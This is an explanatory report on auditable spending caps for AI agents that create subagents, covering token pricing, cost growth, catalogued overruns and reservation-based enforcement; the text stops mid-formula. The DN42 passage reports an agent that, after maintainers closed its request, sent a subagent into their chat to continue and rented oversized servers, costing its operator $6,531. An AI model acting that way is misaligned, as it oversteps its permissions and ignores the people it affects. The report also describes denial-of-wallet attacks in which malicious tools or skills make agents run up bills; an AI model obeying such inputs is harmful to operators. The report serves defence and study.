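# Auditable spending and compute caps for AI agents that create subagents

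## How agents that create subagents spend money and computing time

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web, running commands or editing files. Some agents can create other agents, called subagents, and give them parts of the task, and subagents can sometimes create their own subagents. Every agent in the group makes paid requests to a model, and many also use search services, rented computers or paid data. A spending cap for the group limits the total money or computing time its agents can use for one task. The cap is auditable if someone outside the system can use the system's records to check that the agents stayed within it.

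Companies began to see the problem in their accounts in 2026. That June, Mint reported that agents building their own agents were among the causes of rising corporate AI bills. It also reported that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months and now limited employees to $1,500 of tokens a month per coding tool. The research is just as recent, and much of it consists of preprints (papers released before peer review), many of them by small teams.

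The root agent is the agent that receives the task from a person or a program. A run is everything that the root agent and its descendants do for that task. The delegation tree is the record of which agent created which, and the root budget is the limit on the whole run.

### The agent loop and the bill for it

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models that use tools autonomously in a loop. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as an instruction to list the files in a folder. The program executes any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and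 sends the whole, longer prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

Providers charge for model use by the token, the unit of text a model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token of English is about four characters and that 100 tokens are about 75 words. Providers count the text a model receives as input tokens and the text it generates as output tokens. Output tokens include the reasoning that many models generate before they answer, which users pay for even when they don't see it.

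Output costs roughly five times as much per token as input because it takes more processor time. According to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, a model generates output one token at a time, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs of the model and keeps the processor busy far longer per token than reading does. A price per token is essentially a price for processor time. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines isn't billed per token, but the tokens still occupy its processors.

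When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, those tokens cost less because the server can reuse its earlier work on them. This is called prompt caching. Anthropic's rate card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 lists $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens, and $0.25 per million tokens read from the cache. That discount is unusually steep, since Anthropic's standard cache price is a tenth of the input price. Tool calls can add charges separate from the model's, such as a fee for each web search.

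### Why cost grows with every step

An agent resends old text at every step. Anthropic gives the example of a user asking Claude Code, its coding agent, to fix one failing test. The agent reads the test, reads the file under test, makes the edit, runs the test and reports success. That takes five requests, each containing the entire conversation up to that point. Typically, tens of thousands of tokens go in and a few hundred come out.

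The growth is easy to put into a formula. If the first prompt has c tokens and each step adds a tokens, then n requests send

c·n + a·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens in total. Take a first prompt of 20,000 tokens and 2,000 more per step. An agent that makes 50 requests sends 3.45 million input tokens. One that makes 100 requests sends 11.9 million, about three and a half times as many for twice the steps.

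Caching removes most of the expense, but the cost still grows faster than the conversation. At the Mythos 5.1 prices, the input of the 100-request run would cost $119 without caching and about $5.65 with it, including the surcharge for writing text into a five-minute cache. Bolin notes that the data Codex sends grows quadratically over a conversation, while the model's computation grows only linearly as long as the cache works. The bill's growth falls between the two because cached tokens are discounted but not free. Just over half of the $5.65 pays for re-reading old text. If the model or the list of tools changes, or a pause outlasts the cache's lifetime, the next request processes the whole conversation at full price.

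*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, April 2026 preprint) tested eight models on 500 software problems from public code repositories, with four runs per problem. A single agent used on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, mainly because of input tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team examined more closely, cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work, despite their low price.

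The same experiments suggest that it is hard to set a budget by forecasting costs. The most expensive of the four runs on a problem typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and token use differed by up to 30 times. More expensive runs were not reliably better, since accuracy levelled off at moderate cost. When Bai and colleagues had the models estimate their own token use before starting, the estimates were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. All eight models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but until someone shows that they do, an agent's own estimate is a poor basis for a limit.

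### What a subagent adds

An agent usually creates a subagent through an ordinary tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, the parent agent in Claude Code writes a message describing the task, and the subagent starts with its own context, which is all the text the model can see when it replies. The subagent then runs its own loop and returns only a final report. Because it normally doesn't have the parent's conversation, it may reread what the parent has already read, and each of its requests adds to the charges. An exception is the fork, a subagent that inherits the parent's whole conversation and can therefore reuse the parent's cache at the start.

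Delegation does not always raise the total. In the example above, one agent making 100 requests sent 11.9 million input tokens. Four subagents making 25 requests each, with the same starting prompt and the same growth, would send a total of 4.4 million, not counting the parent's own requests, because each conversation stays shorter. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), a preprint about an agent benchmark, reports that single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average as multi-agent runs. But the two groups had different tasks, and the single agents had the kind that used the most tokens, so the comparison does not show that delegation reduced the tokens needed for any given job.

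In practice, subagents raise total spending because the system does more work. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each searches the web separately. The company reports that this system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, and that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Much of the extra spending evidently improved results, but some was wasted when subagents given vague instructions repeated one another's searches and when early versions created 50 subagents for simple queries.

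Anthropic reported in June 2025 that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. In its cost guide for Claude Code, as of August 2026, Anthropic says that agent teams, which are groups of Claude Code instances working together, use about 7 times as many tokens as a standard session when the members run in plan mode. In this mode, an agent explores and proposes a plan before changing anything. A standard session already involves an agent, so 7 times a session is probably a good deal more than 7 times a chat. Anthropic's factor for one agent was 4, while Bai and colleagues found a factor of 1,200 for coding, so a ratio measured on one kind of task should not be applied to another.

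### How large the tree can get

Averages say little about the worst case, which depends on the shape of the tree. Suppose every agent creates b children and there are d levels below the root. The levels then hold 1, b, b², and so on up to b^d agents. For b greater than 1 the sum is

(b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

With b = 4 and d = 3, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents, 64 of them on the lowest level. Adding a fifth child for every parent would raise the total to 156, while adding a fourth level of subagents instead would raise it to 341.

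Claude Code allows subagents up to three levels below the main conversation by default. Real trees are rarely full, but the formula shows that a limit on each agent still lets total spending grow with the number of agents. If each of the 85 agents may spend $5, the run can spend $425 without any agent exceeding its limit.

### Which limits bound money

Agent software and model providers offer several controls that people loosely call limits. Only a spending cap acts on the total itself.

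| Control | What it does | Does it bound what a run can spend? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notifies someone when spending reaches a chosen level | No |
| Rate limit | Restricts requests or tokens per minute | Only if the run's duration also has a limit |
| Step limit | Restricts the number of turns in one agent's loop | Only together with limits on the number of agents and the cost of each turn |
| Depth limit | Restricts the levels of subagents | No |
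| Concurrency limit | Restricts how many agents run at the same moment | No |
| Spending cap | Refuses a request that would take the total past a set amount | Yes, for the agents and resources it covers |

An alert works only if somebody reads it and acts, and a run with dozens of agents keeps spending in the meantime. Rate limits allow more spending than they seem to. Anthropic's cost guide gives an example limit of 20,000 tokens per minute per user for an organisation of 200 people. At that rate, one user's agents running nonstop for 30 days would use 864 million tokens, which would cost $8,640 at $10 per million.

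Depth and concurrency limits restrict how deeply subagents can nest and how many can run at once, but not how many can be created in total. The 50 subagents of Anthropic's early research system would all fit within a depth limit of 1. Codex had that limit by default in May 2026, along with a maximum of six open agent threads, and OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that the thread limit does not remove the cost risk of allowing deeper nesting. Claude Code by default refuses to start another subagent while 20 are running, but a new one can start when another finishes, and there is no limit on how many a session can create over time.

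A step limit comes closer to a spending cap, since it stops a loop that would otherwise run indefinitely. But in Claude Code, a parent can resume a subagent that has reached its turn limit. Even a strict limit can allow far more spending than intended. If 85 agents may each make 50 model calls, and a call can cost up to $2, the run has a ceiling of $8,500. This does limit model spending, but few people would choose that ceiling for a task meant to cost $20. Step limits are useful for catching a faulty run early, and a system can use them alongside a spending cap.

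### Three questions for a cap on a whole run

To make a cap hold for a whole delegation tree, the software must charge every call to the root budget, however many levels down the call occurs. Suppose instead that an agent with $10 left creates four children, and the software gives each child a new $10 limit. The five agents can now spend a total of $50.

Checking the balance before each call may not keep a run under its limit. Two subagents may check at the same moment, find $1 left, and each make a call that costs 80 cents. Both checks succeed, and the run ends 60 cents over. An agent that holds the provider's access key could also send requests that bypass the check.

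Finally, an outsider must be able to check that the call was stopped. A total displayed by the agent's own software is weak evidence. Anthropic warns that the cost figures in its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, are estimates that can differ from the actual bill, for instance after a price change, and tells developers not to charge their customers based on them. An auditor needs records that the agents could not have altered and a way to compare those records with what the provider charged.

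## How agent runs have exceeded their budgets

Most overruns become public only when the person who paid complains. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues such complaints from GitHub, where users report bugs in software projects. The catalogue has 110 entries from 21 projects, dated 2023 to 2026. Khan counts 63 of them as confirmed incidents, meaning that a user reported an overrun with symptoms others could reproduce. The 47 supplementary entries are 28 cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a feature, and 5 borderline cases. The paper is a June 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher.

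### How Khan found and coded the entries

The projects are mostly agent frameworks, which are libraries that developers use to build agents, such as LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen. Khan selected projects that had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report whose title mentioned runaway costs. He then searched their bug reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". For a first batch, a language model narrowed about 950 search results before he read them, and about 8% ended up in the catalogue. For a second batch, he searched by hand and kept about 83%. Each entry had to name a loss in dollars or tokens, describe a specific mechanism, or include a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem, so an entry need not involve a known sum of money.

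Each entry also has one of four labels: a bug the project fixed (27 entries), a bug it did not fix (55), a maintainer's comment on the problem (7) or a feature request (21). A second person, who had not seen Khan's choices, labelled the entries again. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of ratings on which the two people agreed and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters agreed on 89.4% of 113 ratings. Chance would produce about 35% with these labels, so kappa comes to 0.837, which is high. They had most trouble telling feature requests from unfixed bugs, since a user who asks how to control a cost may mean either.

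Khan's count of 63 confirmed incidents depends on his own judgement. He separated confirmed incidents from supplementary cases in a step that the high kappa does not cover, and 82 entries carry one of the two bug labels.

Khan also sorted the entries into eight mechanisms, for which kappa is only 0.44. His account of this figure is inconsistent, because he reports that a second rater went through all 110 entries without seeing his choices, but later in the same discussion writes that nobody recoded the mechanisms. He calls the eight groups exploratory, and their sizes are rough at best.

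### Why the catalogue gives no rate

The catalogue shows similar failures in projects that different teams built independently. It cannot show how often agent runs exceed their budgets, because Khan chose projects partly for their budget complaints and had no count of the runs that stayed within budget. The catalogue has 18 entries for 2023, 25 for 2024 and 52 for 2025, but the number of agent frameworks and users also grew.

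To check how much his selection mattered, Khan took a second sample of 20 popular agent projects without looking for complaints first. He collected 3,461 bug reports, read 186 of them, and found candidates for the catalogue in 12 projects. The main mechanisms appeared again, so his search terms probably didn't create the pattern. But he was the only person who coded this sample, and he had the full discussion for only about 25 of its 63 candidates (there were also 63 confirmed incidents, by coincidence).

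Open-source bug reports also don't cover commercial products such as the coding tool Cursor, or most of what happens inside companies. The sums there can be far larger. Fortune (2026) mentions reports that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after rolling out access without usage caps. But a company-wide total includes ordinary use by many people as well as runaway agents, so it is weak evidence about individual runs.

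### Eight mechanisms

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | A failing step repeats with nothing to stop it | 27 | 12 |
| Poor cost visibility | Usage figures are missing or wrong | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | Each call sends more text than the last | 13 | 7 |
| Storage | Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | The framework has no working spending limit | 12 | 6 |
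| Delegation fan-out | Several agents draw on one budget at once | 11 | 6 |
| Dropped provider options | A user's setting never takes effect | 6 | 3 |
| Images | An image takes up far more tokens than expected | 6 | 2 |

Retry loops form the largest group. Calls that cost a few cents each become expensive when a tool keeps failing and the agent keeps trying. Some of these loops begin with a model's mistake, such as a tool call with invented arguments, and others begin in the framework. In one entry, a user wanted to turn off retries after a timeout, but the software ignored the setting that limits them. That case fits under both retry loops and dropped provider options, and this kind of overlap helps explain why the raters disagreed so often.

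Poor cost visibility lets overspending go unnoticed for longer. It can also make a cap fail, since software that adds up incomplete usage figures will overestimate the remaining budget. Khan cites four reports of missing or incorrect usage data in Pydantic AI, a Python agent framework.

Context can grow in places that users don't think of as part of the run. DSPy, a library that tunes prompts automatically, built training data into its prompts before any agent started work, and in one case overshot the intended size by 70%. In smolagents, an agent library, context grows in the agent's own loop. A maintainer said the team had decided not to shorten old steps because doing so would introduce silent errors. That concern is reasonable, since an agent that has lost part of its history may fail in ways that nobody notices.

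In Mastra, a third framework, the growth came from a component that observes the agent's work. During runs with many tool calls, it sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call, which would cost $20 at $10 per million input tokens. A cap that counted only the agents' own calls would not have included this spending.

In some of the 12 entries about budget features, the framework had no such feature. In others, the feature worked only through custom code, stopped working after an update, or ignored the cost of the prompt.

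The delegation entries involve the race described earlier, in which several subagents check the same balance before any of them records its spending. Khan reproduced this race with three subagents, which together overspent in all 30 trials.

In one LangChain case, the software inserted an image into the prompt as text, and the request grew to 254,201 input tokens. That was more than the model could accept, so the provider may well have rejected the request without charging for it. With a larger context window, the model would have accepted the request and the provider would have charged for it.

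Khan observes that developers usually fixed these bugs quickly once someone reported them, sometimes on the same day, but he found no case where the fix came before a user had paid. The second observation is weaker than it sounds, because a catalogue of complaints could hardly contain an overrun that nobody suffered. The first applies only to the bugs that projects fixed, and twice as many entries are labelled unfixed as fixed.

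### Four overruns in detail

The largest loss in Khan's catalogue, reported by a single user, is about $2,150. Khan describes a smaller loss in Claude Code in more detail. When a conversation approaches the limit of the model's context, Claude Code replaces the older text with a summary. This step, called compaction, requires a model call. One user's program got stuck in a loop of compactions, and the user spent $235 in four days. The loop probably lasted that long partly because about $59 a day could be mistaken for the bill from a heavy day's work. A patch followed two days after the report. A second entry describes the same pattern and refers to at least ten more reports from August to December 2025.

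*400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight* is a developer's account of an overrun in a system of four cooperating agents. The system usually consumed about 100 million tokens on a busy day. On 24 May 2026 the developer's dashboard showed 262 million input tokens for that day, and by the next morning the agents had used another 134 million. They had made 5,080 requests in about 15 hours, roughly one every 11 seconds. Each request averaged about 78,000 input tokens and only about 600 output tokens, which is typical of agents that resend long conversations. The cost of such a run depends on the model and on caching, which a limit set only in tokens does not take into account. At the Mythos 5.1 prices quoted earlier, 400 million input tokens would cost $4,000 without caching and $100 if the provider could read all of them from the cache.

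The third case involves a subagent, but it did not cause the loss. In May 2026 an operator gave an autonomous agent full access to an Amazon Web Services account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. InfoQ (2026) credits the network engineer Lan Tian with documenting the case. According to *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*, a Korean-language summary, the agent first asked the network's maintainers to register it, saying its instructions did not allow it to write to their code repository. After they closed the request, the agent created a subagent that joined the network's chat channel and announced that data collection was continuing. Meanwhile the main agent rented computers much larger than the job needed, and within a day the operator owed $6,531.30.

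A billing alert would have come too late, since InfoQ notes that cloud alerts run about a day behind actual spending. A cap on model tokens would not have helped much either, because the bill came from the rented computers. The root budget has to cover everything an agent can buy, which in this case was anything the account allowed.

Operators cannot count on a refund when an agent overspends. A Cursor user in the forum thread *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?* reported that an agent had used more than 100 million tokens in a search loop before the user stopped it by hand. The user didn't say whether a subagent was involved. Cursor's support team refused any credit, saying that on-demand charges are non-refundable even when a bug causes them.

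### When someone wants the agent to overspend

None of these overruns needed an attacker. Forcepoint, which sells data security products, makes the same point in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* and adds that security teams rarely watch the cloud bill. That makes it easier for attackers to run up someone else's costs.

The simplest way to run up someone else's bill is to steal an access key. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, Wiggers's InfoQ article on the DN42 case, also describes a three-person agency that was billed $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had obtained its Amazon keys and used them to call Claude models. The agency's own application used a cheaper model, and its expected bill was under $100.

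An attacker can also make the victim's own agent spend the money, without stealing keys. Security researchers call this denial of wallet, a cloud computing term for attacks that cheaply trigger work the victim pays for. Several 2026 preprints test such attacks on agents.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied tools that an agent's operator has approved but an attacker controls. When called, such a tool returns a plausible but inflated result, which stays in the conversation and is billed again at every later step. The total input grows as it does for any agent that resends its history, but the attacker chooses how much each step adds and can encourage more steps. The team tested six variants. Some kept the inflated results constant, while others changed their form, spread them over several tools or started small and grew. One prompted the agent for long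 answers, which cost more per token, and another adjusted its size to stay below any apparent limit.

Across 243 runs on models from six families, the largest total input was 14,293 times the input of the session's first call. Total input also grows without an attack, so this ratio does not measure how much the attack raised the bill. The 100-request run described earlier had no attacker, and its 11.9 million input tokens were 595 times its first prompt. At list prices, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, which was 136 times the 2.5 cents of the most expensive normal session. By itself, keeping old tool results in the conversation raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36% after cache discounts.

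*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) automates the attack further. It starts with a harmless tool server and searches modified versions for ones that draw the agent into long chains of calls while still letting it complete the user's task. The cost of a query rose by up to 658 times, and standard monitors often failed to detect the attack. The experiments used a simulator with prepared tool responses and one tool per task, so the increase may be quite different in a working system.

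*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) examined a different victim, a company that sells an agent service by subscription. The customer pays a fixed fee and the company pays for the tokens, so a malicious customer can cause a loss by keeping the agent busy. In the attack, the agent is asked not to stop until it has confirmed that a background process has finished, and it checks with a tool that reports the process's status. The request and the tool each look legitimate when reviewed separately, and the tool's reports are accurate. But the agent may keep checking for as long as other activity keeps the process from finishing.

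In one task, the number of calls rose from 5 to 200, a 40-fold increase, in all three repetitions. The agent stopped at 200 because that was the experiment's limit. A limit of 20 would have held the increase to 4-fold. The largest increase in any test was to 93.88 times as many requests. These figures come from selected tasks and from attacks that the researchers' system chose for their strength, and are not averages.

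Zhang and colleagues also summarise related experiments. In *Overthinking*, tools that led the agent in circles increased token use by up to 142 times. *Clawdrain* tested a malicious skill (a package of instructions that an agent loads) in a realistic installation with a real model API. It found a factor of 6 to 7, or about 9 in the most expensive configuration. *From Shield to Target* traced attacks that arrive in documents, shared memory or messages from other agents, so one agent in a delegation tree can pass the problem on to others. These studies measure different quantities, so their factors aren't directly comparable, though the realistic installation produced by far the smallest.

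### Defences against cost attacks

Looking for malicious content is a weak defence against these attacks because each call is harmless on its own and the damage comes from the number of calls. Yu and colleagues' tools triggered no alerts in the scanners they tested, and every attacked run passed the checks on the original task.

Deleting old tool results limits the cost but breaks tasks that depend on them. When Zhang and colleagues deleted them, the agent completed only 2 of 12 such tasks with each of two providers. When they compressed the results instead, the agent completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other.

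The team also built checks into the software around the model. Before any tool result goes back into the conversation, these checks limit the prompt's size and growth, the number of further calls and the total spending. When the researchers replayed 41 recurring attacks, the checks contained all of them. In a separate test on 24 workflows, the agent finished 13 under a fixed cap of 10 cents and 22 under a policy that released more money when the work showed progress.

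The second policy is attractive, but it is not a fixed cap. An attacker who can imitate progress can obtain more money, so the policy needs a fixed limit on total spending. A higher fixed cap might also have let some of the interrupted workflows finish, but it would have increased the possible loss.

Zhang and colleagues then scanned 3,830 public code repositories related to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 71 contained any recognisable safeguard of these kinds, and none had all four. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it appears, because the repositories contain tool servers and connection software, but the researchers argue that the limits belong in the software that runs the agent.

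A spending cap limits the loss whether a bug or an attacker causes it. But it also lets an attacker stop the task by using a malicious tool to exhaust the budget. If each subagent can spend only its own share of the root budget, the tool can exhaust that share, but the other agents can keep working. The cap holds only if the software can determine how much a request might cost before sending it. Khan warns that crafted inputs can push the cost of a call above an estimate that developers tuned on ordinary prompts.

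## What one call can cost, and how to reserve for it

Software that enforces a cap has to allow or refuse a call before anyone knows its price, because the provider calculates the charge afterwards from the tokens the call used. The software therefore reserves the most the call could cost and corrects the figure when the reply arrives.

### The price of a call

The charge for one call is a sum of five parts:

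cost = p_in·u + p_w·w + p_r·r + p_out·o + f

Here u is the number of input tokens that don't involve the cache, w is the number the server writes to the cache, r is the number it reads from it, and o is the number of output tokens, including hidden reasoning. Each p is the price per token for its category, and f stands for fees such as the charge for a web search.

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the rates for the model Claude Opus 5.5, here as of November 2026. Suppose an agent is partway through a task and makes a call that includes one web search:

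| Part | Quantity | Price | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 500 tokens | $4 per million | $0.002 |
| Cache writes (five-minute cache) | 3,000 tokens | $5 per million | $0.015 |
| Cache reads | 60,000 tokens | $0.20 per million | $0.012 |
| Output, of which 1,000 tokens are reasoning | 1,500 tokens | $20 per million | $0.030 |
| Web search | 1 search | $10 per thousand | $0.010 |
| Total | | | $0.069 |

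The same call costs 35.7 cents if the cache has expired, because the server has to write all 63,000 tokens to the cache again. The agent can't tell in advance which of the two prices it will pay.

The rates also depend on how the caller sends the request. Anthropic charges 1.1 times the token prices for processing that stays in the United States, twice the normal prices for Opus 5.5 in fast mode, and half for batches of requests that can wait. Input to its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 per million tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. If a prompt is longer, all of it is charged at $0.50 per million. A prompt of 100,000 tokens therefore costs 1 cent, and one more token raises the price to 5 cents. Tokens read from the cache count towards the 100,000-token threshold.

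### The most a call can cost

Before sending a call, the software can estimate the input from the text it is about to send, and it can set a limit on the output. Let Î be an estimate of the input that is at least as large as the true number, M the output limit, and F the most the call can incur in fees. Let p_max be the highest input rate that could apply. The reservation is

R = p_max·Î + p_out·M + F.

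The actual cost cannot exceed R. Every input token is uncached, written to the cache or read from it, so the three counts add up to at most Î, and no input token costs more than p_max. The output is at most M tokens.

In the example, the highest input rate that could apply is $5 per million tokens for cache writes, since the cache may have expired. For an estimated 70,000 input tokens (including the search results), an output limit of 8,000 tokens and one search, the reservation is $0.35 + $0.16 + $0.01 = $0.52.

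The software sends the call only if the sum of the amount already spent, all open reservations and the new reservation fits within the budget. It must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, so that two agents cannot reserve the same dollar. When the reply arrives, the software settles the call by replacing the reservation with the actual charge. In this example, it records 6.9 cents and releases the other 45.1 cents. As long as no charge exceeds its reservation, total spending stays within the budget.

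If the budget has only 50 cents left, the software must refuse this call. But it can also use the formula to find an output limit that the budget can cover:

M = (B − p_max·Î − F)/p_out,

where B is the money left. With 50 cents, that gives 7,000 tokens, so the agent can still make the call with a slightly lower limit.

Khan compared reservation with five other setups on a task where the agent repeatedly retried a failing step, with a cap of 2 cents. Three of the setups limited only the number of steps or turns, and two tracked dollars but checked them only after each call had returned. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 trials, while reservation never did. Those 30 trials were almost identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so they amount to little more than one observation per setup. A more informative test ran reservation 160 times with varying degrees of randomness,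 and no run exceeded its cap.

Khan derives the bound from four main conditions, each of which can fail: the input estimate is never too low, the provider respects the output limit, the rates stay the same, and the usage figures used for settlement are correct.

### When the input estimate is too low

Providers count tokens with a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens by rules specific to each family of models. Khan's library estimates the count from the request's length in bytes and adds a safety margin. For Anthropic's models it doubles the estimate, which narrowly covers the worst undercount he observed, a factor of 1.88 on nested tool descriptions. On three other sets totaling 243 prompts, the estimate was never too low, but a provider can change its tokenizer and make the margin too small.

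The provider may also bill for input that the caller did not send. Anthropic adds 286 tokens of instructions to an Opus 5.5 request that offers tools, and its standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, OpenAI's server adds the earlier messages to a request that belongs to a stored conversation. Files can also cost more than expected, because models from GPT-5.6 onwards use high-quality file rendering by default.

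The cost of tools that the provider runs during a call is harder to estimate. When a model fetches a web page this way, the page becomes part of the input. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper is about 125,000 tokens, which would cost 50 cents at Opus 5.5's input price, nearly the whole reservation in the example. Anthropic has a setting that limits how much text a fetch can add, and a reservation is sound only if the caller sets such limits.

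Near a price step, a small undercount of tokens can leave the reservation far too small. If the software estimates 95,000 tokens for a Haiku 5.5 prompt, it reserves just under 1 cent for the input. If the true count is 101,000, about 6% higher, the input costs just over 5 cents, more than five times the amount reserved.

### Reasoning tokens and the output limit

According to Khan, reasoning models break the second condition. He writes that providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover, and that this reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. If that were true of a model, its output limit would not bound the cost of a call. Khan names reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as examples.

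For OpenAI and Anthropic, current documentation contradicts him. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says the max_output_tokens setting limits reasoning and the final answer together, as does its API reference. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes the corresponding setting, max_tokens, as a hard cap on thinking and response text combined. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* confirms this for Claude models used through Amazon.

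Reserving for the full max_tokens avoids the risk that a call will exceed its reservation because the model thinks for longer than expected. Some Claude models also accept a separate budget for thinking, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls this budget a target, not a strict cap. Khan's library reserves for the expected visible answer plus an allowance for reasoning, which equalled a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens in the configuration he tested. A model that overruns its target could exceed such a reservation.

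For other models, it is less certain that reasoning counts towards the limit. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, and its *Reasoning Tokens* says only that reasoning counts towards the limit on most of them. It also gives an example in which a request with a limit of 300 tokens returned 302, so a reservation should allow for a few tokens over the limit.

APIYI, a company that resells access to models, reports a much larger discrepancy for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. It set the output limit to 1 token and was billed for 1,054, of which 1,045 were reasoning. At Alibaba's list price of $6 per million output tokens, as quoted by APIYI, that is only 0.6 cents, but it is over a thousand times the reservation for output. Qwen's documentation describes a separate setting that caps reasoning, but APIYI found that changing its value had no effect. The discrepancy could come from APIYI's software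 rather than the model. Developers can check any model cheaply by sending it a hard question with a very low output limit and reading the reported usage.

A limit that includes reasoning protects the budget, but OpenAI warns that a model may use the whole limit on reasoning, leaving the user to pay for a call that returns no answer. A user reported this in the forum post *Responses API* (2026). OpenAI suggests that developers starting out with these models allow at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. At Opus 5.5's output price, that means reserving 50 cents for output alone, even if the call needs only a few hundred tokens.

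Changing models can have the same effect. AWS notes that the same request that ran without thinking on Claude Sonnet 4.6 will run with thinking on Claude Sonnet 5. The old output limit still bounds the cost, but it may now cut off answers that used to fit.

Low limits can also stop an agent from shortening its own history. OpenAI rejects compaction requests with an output limit below 20,000 tokens. Shorter prompts would help an agent most when it is near the end of its budget, but by then it may be unable to reserve that many tokens.

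### When prices or usage reports are wrong

Software calculates a reservation from stored prices, which can be out of date. Anthropic announced that the price of Claude Sonnet 5 would rise on 1 September 2026 from $2 to $3 per million input tokens and from $10 to $15 per million output tokens, but later cancelled the increase. If it had gone ahead, software still using the old prices would have reserved only two thirds of the money it needed.

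According to Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, the Agent SDK calculates costs from a price table that comes with each version, so an old version may not recognise a new model. The SDK marks that model's price basis as unknown. A strict cap should block a call if the software has no reliable price for it.

The fourth condition concerns settlement. Khan simulated a provider that reported only part of each charge, with 1,000 sessions per setting and a cap of 2 cents. When the reports were accurate, no session exceeded the cap. When the provider reported half of each charge, 666 sessions exceeded it, and the mean overshoot was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by 137.9% on average. The software released the unreported part of each charge as if it were unspent, so it did not detect the overspending.

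Correcting the ledger against the true charges after every third call reduced the average overshoot in a matched run from 138.0% to 22.9%. This requires a second source for the charges, which the simulation assumed was available. Software can also avoid relying on reports by never releasing the unused part of a reservation. The cap then holds no matter how false the reports are, but each 6.9-cent call in the example would use up 52 cents of the budget.

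Usage figures can also be wrong by accident. If the caller cancels a reply before the model finishes it, the message with the final token count may never arrive. In the Agent SDK, the output count attached to each step is a placeholder from the start of the reply, and the real count appears in the result at the end. A developer who settles each step with the placeholder will release too much of the reserved money.

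### The cost of reserving too much

Khan says his default estimator reserves 4 to 6 times a call's actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.20 times and the median was 2.51, so a minority of calls with very high ratios account for much of the mean. An adaptive version of the estimator lowered the median from 2.51 to 2.11 without slowing the calls, a smaller improvement than a comparison with "4 to 6 times" would suggest.

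Getting the token count from the provider's tokenizer reduced the ratio to between 1.0 and 1.1. Each query took 939 to 1,749 milliseconds on average, which would add about one and a half to three minutes to a run of 100 calls.

Exact counts probably wouldn't help a typical agent this much. A tokenizer can count the input, but it can't predict how long the answer will be or whether the input will still be cached. In the Opus 5.5 example, an exact input count of 63,500 tokens would lower the reservation from 52 cents to about 49, still seven times the actual cost. Most of the excess comes from pricing the input as cache writes when nearly all of it turns out to be cheaper cache reads, and most of the rest comes from reserving for output the model never generates. Khan's ratio near 1 can only apply to calls where there is little uncertainty about output length and caching.

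A larger safety margin also leaves more of the reserved money unspent. When Khan raised the margin from 1 to 3 times the estimate on one workload, the share of reserved money that calls actually spent fell from 60.1% to 30.4%. None of the 75 runs exceeded the cap at any margin, so the larger margins prevented no overruns on that workload. They are meant to cover unusual requests, such as those with nested tool descriptions.

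Reserving too much makes the last part of a budget hard to use, though it doesn't make a run more expensive, because settlement releases the excess. Khan tested this with Rig, a framework for building agents, by giving an agent 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the software blocked the other 18. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost, but the reservations averaged slightly over 1 cent each, 5.64 times the actual cost.

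The loss matters less when the budget is large compared with a single reservation. A run with a $20 budget and 52-cent reservations can leave at most 52 cents, or 2.6%, unusable. But large reservations also limit how many agents can work at once. With $5 left, only nine such calls can be open at the same time, although together they would probably cost about 62 cents.

### Why a budget needs several numbers

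So far, the budget has been a single sum of money. It is safer to keep it as a vector, which is a list of separate limits, for example on money, tokens, calls and time. A call must then fit within every limit:

s_j + q_j + r_j ≤ B_j for each resource j,

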